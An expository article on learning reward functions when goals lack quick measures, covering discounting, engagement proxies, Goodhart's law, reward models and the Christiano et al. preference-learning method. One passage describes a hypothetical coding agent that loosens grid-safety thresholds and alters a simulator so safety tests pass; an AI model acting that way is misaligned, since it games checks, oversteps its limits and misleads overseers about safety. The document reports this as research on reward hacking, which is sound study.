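# Learning Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning When the Goal Has No Quick Measure

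## Reinforcement learning and goals that cannot be measured quickly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error which actions maximise a numerical reward. Its designers supply a rule for scoring what happens, and training adjusts the system's behaviour to raise the score. This differs from supervised learning, where every training example comes with the correct answer. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers. Its best-known successes are in games. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recounts how the program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, when experts had expected play of that standard to be at least ten years away.

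A game has a built-in score, but many tasks that people might want a reinforcement learning system to do have no score, or none that anyone can compute soon after the system acts. For example, a forecast of a law's effects or a choice of news for a reader can be good or bad, but the evidence is slow or expensive to gather. Designers then have to use some other number as the reward, and the system will learn to do whatever raises it.

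### States, rewards and returns

At each step, a reinforcement learning system is in some *state*, the part of the situation that matters for its next decision, such as the position on a board, the last few frames of a video game, or what a news service has on file about a reader. The system takes an *action*, the state changes, and the *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to the state or action. The system chooses its actions using a *policy*, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for every available action, and training is the search for a better policy.

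The largest reward on offer is not always the one to take, because a move that pays now may spoil the position later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The system therefore has a mild incentive to hurry. According to the overview, discounting is also equivalent to assuming that the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so 0.99 suits a system that should expect to run for about a hundred steps.

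A horizon of a hundred steps may be enough for a short game, but it is very short elsewhere. If a news service shows a reader 30 stories a day and counts each as a step, a year is 10,950 steps. At γ = 0.99, a result at the end of that year has no practical weight. To give it half its undiscounted weight, the designer would need a γ of about 0.99994. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, point out that laboratory researchers may tune the horizon until they get the behaviour they want, whereas in a deployed system the choice of horizon determines which burdens fall on other people.

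Most methods also estimate *value*, the return the system can expect from a given state or from a given action in that state. For noughts and crosses, a programmer can keep these estimates in a table with one entry for each position. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network computes the estimates instead. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the same network design on seven Atari games. The network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and estimated the return that would follow each legal action. The system usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Training compared the estimate for the action taken with the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, and changed the network's weights to narrow the gap. After 10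 million frames, the system did better than all earlier methods on six of the seven games and better than a human expert on three.

The network generalises, so it can give a sensible estimate for a new screen that resembles earlier ones. It does not help determine whether the reward is the right one, and if the reward is badly chosen, a better network only makes the agent pursue it more effectively.

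### From games to tasks without a score

In the Atari experiments, the reward was the change in the game score, which the emulator supplied automatically at every step. Learning was still not trivial because, as Mnih and colleagues stress, feedback on an action may come only after thousands of steps. But several thousand frames at 60 a second last only a minute or two, and a computer can replay the game any number of times. Go is harder in this respect because the result that counts comes at the end of the game, but the rules determine that result unambiguously, and a program can play against itself for hours.

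Some practical uses of reinforcement learning resemble games because they have a quick measure of success. Lambert and colleagues mention controlling a nuclear reactor and compressing video, where instrument readings or file sizes can serve as a reward. Three other tasks lack such a convenient measure.

When the task is to predict long-term consequences, the system receives a proposal, such as a change to a town's parking charges, and its action is a forecast of the effects, which the town discovers over several years. In selecting news, the state is the service's information about a reader and the day's stories, and the action is the story it shows. *DRN*, a framework for news recommendation, treats this as a deep reinforcement learning problem and applies the same family of methods that learned to play the Atari games. The service can measure clicks within seconds, but clicks don't show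 whether the reader was better informed by the end of the year. In clarifying what a person wants, the actions are questions and suggestions, and a good outcome is that the person reaches a view they can stand by, which no instrument can measure directly.

### Why the quick measure is missing

A quick measure can be missing because the result arrives late, because judging it takes a lot of thought, or because the person has not yet worked out what they want. A couple who ask an adviser to help them choose between two flats can face all three problems. They can learn some of what matters only by living there, such as whether damp comes through in January. They could learn other things today with enough work, by reading both leases closely, pricing the heating, and trying the journey to work at eight in the morning. They have not yet formed a preference between a garden and a short commute,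 because they have never had to choose between them. A designer who wants a quick measure of the advice can ask the couple for a star rating as they leave the office, but the rating will carry very little information about any of this.

The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. Waiting until winter will reveal the damp, and a patient friend with legal training could assess the leases this week. Neither waiting nor the friend would help much with the garden, because the couple still have to form a preference, perhaps by answering questions or by picturing an ordinary Tuesday in each place.

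*Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of research slides by Evans, deals mainly with the time and effort that thinking takes. It defines a *slow judgment* as the verdict a person reaches after long reasoning, research or discussion with experts, for example over five days, and a *fast judgment* as the same person's verdict after seconds. Evans adds that the slow judgments of ultimate interest depend on preferences, so they are not objectively true or false. This is close to the case of unformed wants but does not quite cover it, because Evans treats the verdict after five days as a definite thing to predict. A person who starts with no settled preference may well reach different verdicts depending on which considerations come up along the way.

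Another difficulty, easy to confuse with these, is that people often cannot write down a goal they recognise at a glance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Anyone can see whether the egg is scrambled, but it is not clear how to express this as a function of the robot's sensors. The paper's algorithm addresses that problem well by learning a reward function from people's choices between short video clips. But it relies on people being able to judge what they see within seconds, and they cannot do this for the damp, the leases or the garden.

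### Why waiting is not enough

When results arrive within minutes, a system can act, record the results and use them as the reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This fails when results take months or years, first because there are so few examples. If 10,000 readers each give one careful verdict on a year of news, the service has 10,000 rewards to learn from. The Atari system trained on 10 million frames, with a reward (often zero) at every step, even though its games were simple.

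The delay itself slows learning, which proceeds in rounds of acting, scoring and adjusting. If each score takes a year to arrive, ten rounds take a decade. Conditions also change in the meantime, and the system itself can contribute to the change. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, a news recommender that optimises for clickthrough may lead editors to write more attention-grabbing headlines, so the stories on offer at the end of the year differ from those at the start. By then the service has probably replaced the policy as well, so the score applies to one that is no longer in use.

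Each result also depends on many actions. At 30 stories a day, a yearly result reflects 10,950 choices, along with everything else that happened to the reader that year. Researchers use the term *credit assignment* for working out which earlier actions caused a later result. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that estimates based on complete sequences of events have very high variance, because each return adds up many random rewards. Distant results require a γ close to 1, which tends to make this worse. Setting γ to exactly 1 can also remove guidance altogether. In the overview's small grid world, it makes every action look equally good, since the system can always reach the goal eventually.

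A very large platform can overcome the shortage of examples, because it can record at no cost whether its hundreds of millions of users are still there in a year. But the delay and the credit assignment problem remain. The 2022 paper *PrefRec* describes the consequence for recommender systems: they have been remarkably successful at optimising immediate engagement, but long-term engagement remains difficult to improve, and suitable rewards for it are hard to design. Continued use is also among the easiest late results to record, whereas nobody logs whether a reader understood an election better.

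Even after waiting, the couple with the two flats won't know how they would have lived in the one they didn't take. A year in a flat with a garden may also change how much they care about gardens.

### Optimising a proxy or predicting the verdict

The *target* is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the target, which is necessary when the true result is too slow to train on. Online services commonly use *engagement* as a proxy, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, shares and return visits. *Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes advertising systems that maximise the expected number of clicks. A *reward model* is a neural network that engineers train to predict how people would score or rank behaviour, and then use as the reward function. Training a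 system against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Proxies are not always harmful. Mnih and colleagues used a mild one during training, replacing every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1 so that a single learning rate would suit all seven games. They acknowledged that this kept the system from telling large gains from small ones. But they tested it on the unmodified games, where any serious loss of performance would have shown up in the true score. When the goal has no quick measure, that check is also missing, and a proxy can go wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

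The basic choice is between optimising a proxy that is easy to measure and learning to predict a slow judgment. Evans's examples of such proxies include people's quick judgments, advertising revenue, stock prices and hand-designed rewards. To predict slow judgments, designers collect a limited number of them and train a model to estimate the rest. The model can use these proxies as evidence. For example, a reader's opinion after twenty seconds helps to estimate what the same reader would conclude after five days. The system tries to maximise the estimated conclusion and uses the twenty-second opinion only as an input.

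Prediction is necessary because direct judgment takes too much human time. Even at five seconds per judgment, scoring each of the 10 million Atari frames by hand would take nearly 14,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues consider direct human reward impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, they needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. If each judgment took five days, even a thousand judgments would occupy one person for about twenty working years.

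A reward model is still a stand-in for the actual goal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human judgments as an indirect metric for the target reward, and the model only predicts those judgments, so error can enter at either stage. Unlike a click count, though, a reward model can be corrected by having people judge more cases of the kind it gets wrong. Collecting more clicks does not make them a better measure of whether someone is well informed. Both approaches also assume that a single number, added up over time, can express what people want. Researchers call this assumption the reward hypothesis, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes that whether it holds depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

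Optimising for quick signals appeals to companies because the data already exist, standard methods apply, and the signals correlate with considered judgment. Evans therefore sets a demanding standard for the alternative. A system that optimises for slow judgments should need a training set of similar size, respond about as fast in use, and not take twenty times as long to train. He expects a system that optimises for quick signals to do well by considered judgment at first, but eventually to diverge from it.

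## Why optimising an easy measure departs from what people want

The divergence that Evans expects is an instance of *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark by Charles Goodhart on monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular. Researchers have only recently expressed the law mathematically, and their results point to several causes. A measure may contain errors, omit things that people care about, or record behaviour that people regret. The harm ranges from a gain half as large as it appears to an unlimited loss.

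### Selecting for error

A service that ranks news stories by a score will pick good stories, but it will also pick stories that the score overrates. Write the score as

M = G + ξ

where M is the proxy, G is the goal (here, the story's true value to the reader) and ξ (xi) is the error. Suppose that value and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. A high score is then as likely to come from one as from the other, so on average they contribute equally, and only half of any rise in the proxy is a rise in value.

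If value and error each have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring story out of ten will have a score of about 2.2 and a value of about 1.1. The top-scoring story out of a thousand will have a score of about 4.6 and a value of about 2.3. The reader gains from the wider search, but the service overestimates its pick by a factor of two in both cases, and it usually misses the best of the thousand, whose value is about 3.2.

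Majka and El-Mhamdi give a more general formula for the normal case. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the expected value of the goal approaches

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them. Equal variances and zero covariance give one half. If the error has four times the variance of the goal, the share drops to a fifth. They state the result for a goal that varies more than the error, which keeps a + c above zero. Without that condition the fraction can turn negative: a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −1/4, so choosing higher scores lowers the expected value. A news service could end up here if the headlines that attract the most undeserved clicks tend to sit on the weakest stories.

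The paper also proves that the correlation between proxy and goal, measured only among the options above the threshold, shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The proxy scores of these options bunch together while their true values still differ, so the proxy becomes of little use for ranking them.

All this depends on very large errors being very rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to proxies. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the expected value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options. Picking the top scorers is then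 no better than picking at random, because their high scores come from error. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the expected value keeps growing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, introduced a distinction between a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, and a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to four outcomes:

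| Form | What happens as the system pushes the proxy higher |
|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy's correlation with the goal fades, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

Their example of the strong form combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error, with large errors occurring where the goal's value is low. Raising the proxy then drives the expected value of the goal to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is a single constructed case, but it shows that the relationship between error and goal can matter as much as their tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the same classification to argue for limiting how hard developers optimise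 general-purpose AI, because the outcome gets worse as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

There is little evidence about which case applies in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two language reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, although one was ambiguous. They add that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value, and that heavy tails are common enough elsewhere that future rewards may have them too. They did not test clicks or shares, where a few items often get much of the total.

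### Leaving out part of the goal

Better measurement can reduce random error, but it cannot correct for something the measure leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The world has L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each, but the proxy depends on only J < L of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing together indefinitely. The system improves the proxy step by step until it is as high as the resource limit allows.

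The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents the user's finite attention and the space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

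Suppose that revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in the proxy, start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being start at about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The proxy has then risen from 6 to 14.1, but the total has fallen from 20 to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

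A short proof shows that this happens generally. If the system converges to a stable state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums over separate attributes, each attribute brings less benefit per unit of resource as it grows, with the benefit tending to zero, and the resources needed for a further unit never become negligible. The second is that at least one omitted attribute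 can fall far enough. If attributes cannot fall below zero, as in the figures above, the damage stops at 14.1.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and notes that the conditions are hard to interpret. One NeurIPS reviewer (2020) summarised the theorem as, roughly, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. That summary fairly conveys how much the result depends on its assumptions. A designer also can't tell from the theorem when the downturn will begin, and a real service might stop improving its proxy long before then. The more useful lesson for a designer is that the early results look good. In the example, an evaluation during the first half of the process would have found the proxy and the total rising together.

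### Behaviour that does not reveal preference

Even a complete and accurate record of what people do can mislead us about what they want, because people do things they would rather not do. This contradicts the assumption economists call *revealed preference*, that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host who refills the bowl may be doing the guest a disservice.

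Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves who share control of a scrolling session. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, the content's *moreishness*, and the user then continues without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q, the content's *span*. The user also gives up W per item, which is what they could have gained by doing something else. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

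A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Afterwards the user would like to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next item. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Therefore:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

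The reflective self can foresee all this, and if the expected utility is negative the user does not open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
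| At the limit | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that sees only session lengths cannot tell a user who gains 10 from a user who gains nothing, since both consume ten items. If the platform then makes its content slightly more moreish, the user quits, so the platform sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour and does not require a profit motive.

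People may also value content that they find hard to put down, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose that v rises by the same amount as p, again starting from p = 0 and v = 2, with q = 0.8. As p rises to 0.55, utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 and sessions grow from 5 items to about 6. Engagement is a good guide up to that point, but beyond it sessions keep growing, to more than 14 items, while utility falls to zero. Whether a platform should maximise engagement therefore depends on the content it can choose from and how the value of that content changes as it becomes more engaging.

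Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most useful, the most engaging content must be more moreish (harder to stop consuming), or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough. This wastes the user's time even when the user has no problem of self-control.

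The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth, that the items are independent, and that using the platform does not change what anyone wants. It also assumes that a person's reflective judgment shows what they really want. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and feels vaguely guilty the next day might not agree that the guilt is a better guide than the enjoyment.

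### Predicting behaviour when the goal is a state of mind

The same difficulty arises beyond scrolling. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, observe that many algorithms predict what people will do, while their designers hope to learn what people prefer or believe. They compare this with sonar. A submarine commander receives only the times when echoes return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn them into distances. Inferring a mental state from behaviour likewise requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour, and they call such tasks *inversion problems*.

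The behaviour to be predicted might be a click. Suppose that readers click headline A with probability 0.30, and that the story is worth −1 to anyone who reads it, because it is misleading or upsetting to no purpose. They click headline B with probability 0.10, and its story is worth +2. If a headline that nobody clicks is worth nothing, the expected value of showing each one is:

A: 0.30 × (−1) = −0.30

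B: 0.10 × 2 = +0.20

A system that maximises clicks shows A, although B is better by half a unit each time. Data from a million more readers might correct the estimate of A's click rate from 0.300 to 0.302, but it would not show that A's story is worth −1 to each reader. Asking a few hundred people who had read the stories would probably reverse the decision. A would be the better choice only if its story were worth more than about +0.67 per reader.

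Expert judgments have the same problem, and designers fit reward models to evaluators' judgments. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm trained to predict a radiologist's reports learns from late-shift reports as well as early ones, and according to their survey of the field, such algorithms typically do not record how long the doctor had been working. A network trained on quick ratings of policy forecasts could similarly become very good at predicting a hurried evaluator's ratings.

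The paper's main field evidence is an audit of Facebook, which found that the Feed algorithm ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another ethnic group or religion, although users said on reflection that they valued those posts equally. Facebook's ranking of potential new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure also appeared to increase the bias. Together, these results make automatic behaviour a plausible cause, though the platform's own ranking adds influences that a laboratory cannot fully reproduce.

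Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues have no general method for solving inversion problems and say that most of the necessary tools do not yet exist, but they suggest some partial remedies. Reading an article to the end or commenting on it is usually more deliberate than clicking, so a gap between these signals can help identify where clicks are least trustworthy. A service can also use a small survey to estimate how behaviour relates to satisfaction for different kinds of people and content, then apply that relationship to its much larger records of behaviour. This assumes that the relationship stays stable. Balancing several engagement measures against one another is not a substitute, because all of them may miss what matters.

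### A theorem about very capable systems

In the results so far, the harm depends on the kind of error, omission or content involved. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that almost any fixed consequentialist objective will lead to disaster when the system is sufficiently capable. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it depends only on outcomes and not on how the system brought them about. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy in advance, and the system then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

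Marklund and colleagues count performance as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best expected result of a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies still, which is useless but does little damage. *Primordial value* is the best expected result when a fully informed system maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The paper assumes that primordial value is much lower than contemporary value.

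Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain if the system is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / attainability

D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what a system would achieve with an unrelated goal. (Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin-flip distributions, the first with a success probability equal to the threshold and the second with a success probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.) Attainability is calculated for the single outcome that is easiest to reach. It is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about that outcome if it tried. This probability is tiny when outcomes are long, detailed histories. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible,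 so the proxy has to specify a safe one, then a fallback in case that one is out of reach, and so on down a very long list.

For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the result of an unrelated goal is 0.001, and attainability is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. Each choice a person makes between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures would be far larger, since specifying even one outcome might take terabytes.

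The theorem requires two strong conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so a system that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about another that differs by a single detail. Which outcomes are attainable must also be unrelated to how good they are. Reward models work only because the first condition is false, since people's judgments about one case carry over to similar cases. A second theorem relaxes this condition by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation inside a group and none between groups. The bound keeps its form, but attainability now refers to whole groups, which can make the requirement much smaller. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would remain very large in practice, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. They leave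 to future work intermediate kinds of generalisation, which are closer to what neural networks do.

The paper's example of a failure is more persuasive than its numbers. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every possible trick beforehand. An incompetent agent would have done no harm here, because it could not have got its changes accepted.

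The theorem applies to a system that keeps optimising a fixed objective with full knowledge of its environment. Developers usually stop training and then deploy a network with fixed weights, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. A news recommender that picks from today's stories also has far less power than the theorem assumes.

### When an easy measure is good enough

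In the headline example, clicks would rank the stories correctly if both were worth +2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that the user loses little utility when a platform maximises engagement, provided that none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, every item's average value lies within 0.05 of 2, and the user consumes 5 items of the most useful content. By their bound, the user then loses at most about 0.6, out of a utility of about 5.

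A platform cannot directly observe how moreish its content is, but it can use surveys to test for this. If the changes that increase engagement also increase reported satisfaction, the platform can make full use of its behavioural data. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and users might welcome help in stopping. The surveys can be small because they only need to check whether engagement is a good proxy.

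Another approach is to keep the proxy but optimise it less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that true reward commonly rises and then falls as a system optimises a proxy. The paper treats reward functions as directions in space and measures the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A designer who knows an upper limit for that angle can calculate a safe point at which to stop. Stopping early always gives up proxy reward and may also give up true reward, because the stopping point must be safe for every true reward function within that limit, including many that would have gone on improving.

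Developers who use RLHF often penalise the trained policy for moving away from the original model's behaviour, which helps limit overoptimisation of the learned reward model. Kwa and colleagues show that this protection depends on the tails of the reward model's error distribution. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a weak penalty still allows large gains in true value. If they are heavy-tailed, a policy can behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an output that the reward model vastly overrates. Such outputs are rare enough to incur almost no penalty but score high enough to raise the average reward, so the proxy can rise greatly with no gain in true value. Putting an upper limit on the reward prevents this particular failure.

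Marklund and colleagues also find that limited optimisation of a proxy can help. Under a result they call Goldilocks' Law, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than contemporary value, however little information the designer can convey, provided that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. The result shows that such a combination exists, but not how to find it.

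Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as conditions change. The designer includes whichever attributes currently give the most utility per unit of resource, lets the system improve them a little, and then chooses again. In the recommender example, the designer should optimise revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop. The method guarantees improvement if the system works slowly enough for the designer to keep up and sacrifices omitted attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy. A system that wastes resources can do unlimited harm between two updates, and the only safe response to the worst such system is to switch it off at once. They also consider a system that leaves every omitted attribute untouched, so any gain in the proxy is real, but they concede that this is hard to build when nobody can list the attributes. In their model,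 combining the two remedies would lead to the best possible state.

To make these updates, the designer has to see how well-being and diversity are changing and judge how much a little more of each would be worth. When changes in a target take a year to appear, the designer either slows the system down to wait for them or relies on an estimate.

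## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

Designers can obtain such an estimate by training a neural network on people's judgments. Most of what researchers know about this comes from judgments that take a few seconds, because they can collect thousands of them. The standard method goes back to the 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, which learned from people's choices between short video clips.

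### The training cycle

The policy and the reward model, which scores every step, are both neural networks. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell.
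3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far, leaving out the pairs that the person could not compare.

The cycle then repeats. As the policy improves, it reaches new situations. The person compares clips of these situations, and their choices correct the reward model's predictions in those situations. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues gathered a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest less and less often during training.

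In another experiment, collecting every comparison at the start produced a reward model that captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned to maximise that part. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

### From choices to rewards

The person only picks clips, so the algorithm has to infer rewards from choices. It adds up the reward model's outputs over each clip, which gives totals S₁ and S₂, and converts the totals into a predicted choice:

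P(first clip preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

Suppose that the rewards add up to 3.0 over the first clip and 2.0 over the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e³/(e³ + e²) = 20.1/27.5 = 0.73. The *cross-entropy loss* then measures how badly the prediction fits the actual choice:

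loss = −(μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the predicted probabilities for the two clips. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and for a tie both are one half. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they chose the second. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the sum of these losses over all comparisons. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two totals is proportional to the error in the prediction, so the unexpected choice has nearly three times the effect of the expected one (0.73 against 0.27).

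The prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding 5 to both leaves the probability at 0.73, so the comparisons cannot determine a zero point for the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy.

People also sometimes press the wrong button. If two totals differ by 10, one such mistake produces a loss of 10, and training may distort the network's other predictions to reduce it. The algorithm therefore includes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. No predicted probability can then exceed 0.95, and the loss from one mistake can't exceed about 3.

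### Which questions to ask

Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled outputs to get the reward. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show the person. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the probability that the person would prefer the first option, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would go to the person before one with 0.74, 0.73 and 0.71. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the person's answer.

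"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In the robot experiments, comparisons were also easier for the network to learn from, even when the scores were the clips' true total rewards. This is probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the rewards were only +1, 0 or −1, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

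For the same number of judgments, clips worked better than single frames. A person needs some time just to understand what is happening, so very short clips waste effort. Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which judgment time depended on viewing time rather than on getting oriented.

### Results on robots and Atari games

The researchers first tested the system on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from it and used only to check the results. They then taught it three behaviours for which no reward function existed.

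| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most; better than the true reward on one |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with traffic in the driving game *Enduro* | about 1,300 | Level with other cars for much of the time |

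Contractors spent three to five seconds on the average comparison, so even the Atari games needed only about five hours of human time each. At the US minimum wage, that time cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing.

The system sometimes learned more from human choices than from the game's official score. In *Enduro*, an untrained system that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. But in *Qbert*, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. These comparisons between games are only suggestive, since Christiano and colleagues ran each experiment with real human feedback only once.

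### From video clips to text

Researchers soon applied learned rewards to writing, where the usual automatic measures were poor. Developers of summarisation systems commonly used ROUGE, which counts how many word sequences from a human-written reference summary appear in the generated one. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The correlation was only about 0.3, and about 60% of the summaries with high ROUGE scores did not get high human ratings.

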